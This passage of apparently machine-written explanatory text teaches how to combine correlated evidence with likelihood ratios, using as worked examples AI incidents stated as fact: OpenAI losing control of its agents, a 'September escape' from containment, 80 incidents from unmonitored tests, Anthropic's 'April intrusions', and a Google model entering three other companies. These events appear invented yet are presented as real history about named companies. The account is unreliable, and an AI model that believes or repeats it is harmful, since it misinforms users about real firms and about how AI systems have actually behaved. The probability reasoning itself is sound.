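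We shouldn't multiply the ratios of items that share a cause as if they were independent. The admission and the published warnings are in one row because both followed from the exposure of one attack. The same problem arises with OpenAI's two pauses and the shelved release, which are evidence on the different task of correcting faults. All three happened within about two months, while the company was under intense scrutiny for losing control of its agents. Once we know about the first pause, the others are less surprising whichever kind of company OpenAI is. Giving each a ratio of 2 and multiplying to get 8, or a probability of 89% from even odds, would therefore overstate the evidence.

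The correct method is to ask how much each new item adds to what we already know. Suppose that among companies that had made the first pause, 80% of trustworthy ones and 70% of untrustworthy ones would make the second. The second pause then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14. If the shelved release has a ratio of 1.3 on the same basis, and the first pause has a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is about 3 (2 × 1.14 × 1.3). Starting from even odds, that gives a 75% probability that the company is trustworthy.

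The same mistake of treating related incidents as independent evidence can make a company look far too bad. Many of the 80 incidents may have come from one decision to leave a class of tests unmonitored. A critic who halved the odds that the company is trustworthy for each of the 80 would reach an absurd figure of about one in 10^24. The September escape should count separately as evidence about containment because it happened after OpenAI had tried to fix the problem.

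The date Anthropic discovered the April intrusions could matter more than anything else we know about its reporting. If it discovered them in late July and announced them within days, one might assign a ratio of 2 and reach 67%. If its staff had known since April, a ratio of 1/3 would be more reasonable, and the probability would fall to 25%. For Google, the date it notified the three companies its model had entered could matter just as much.
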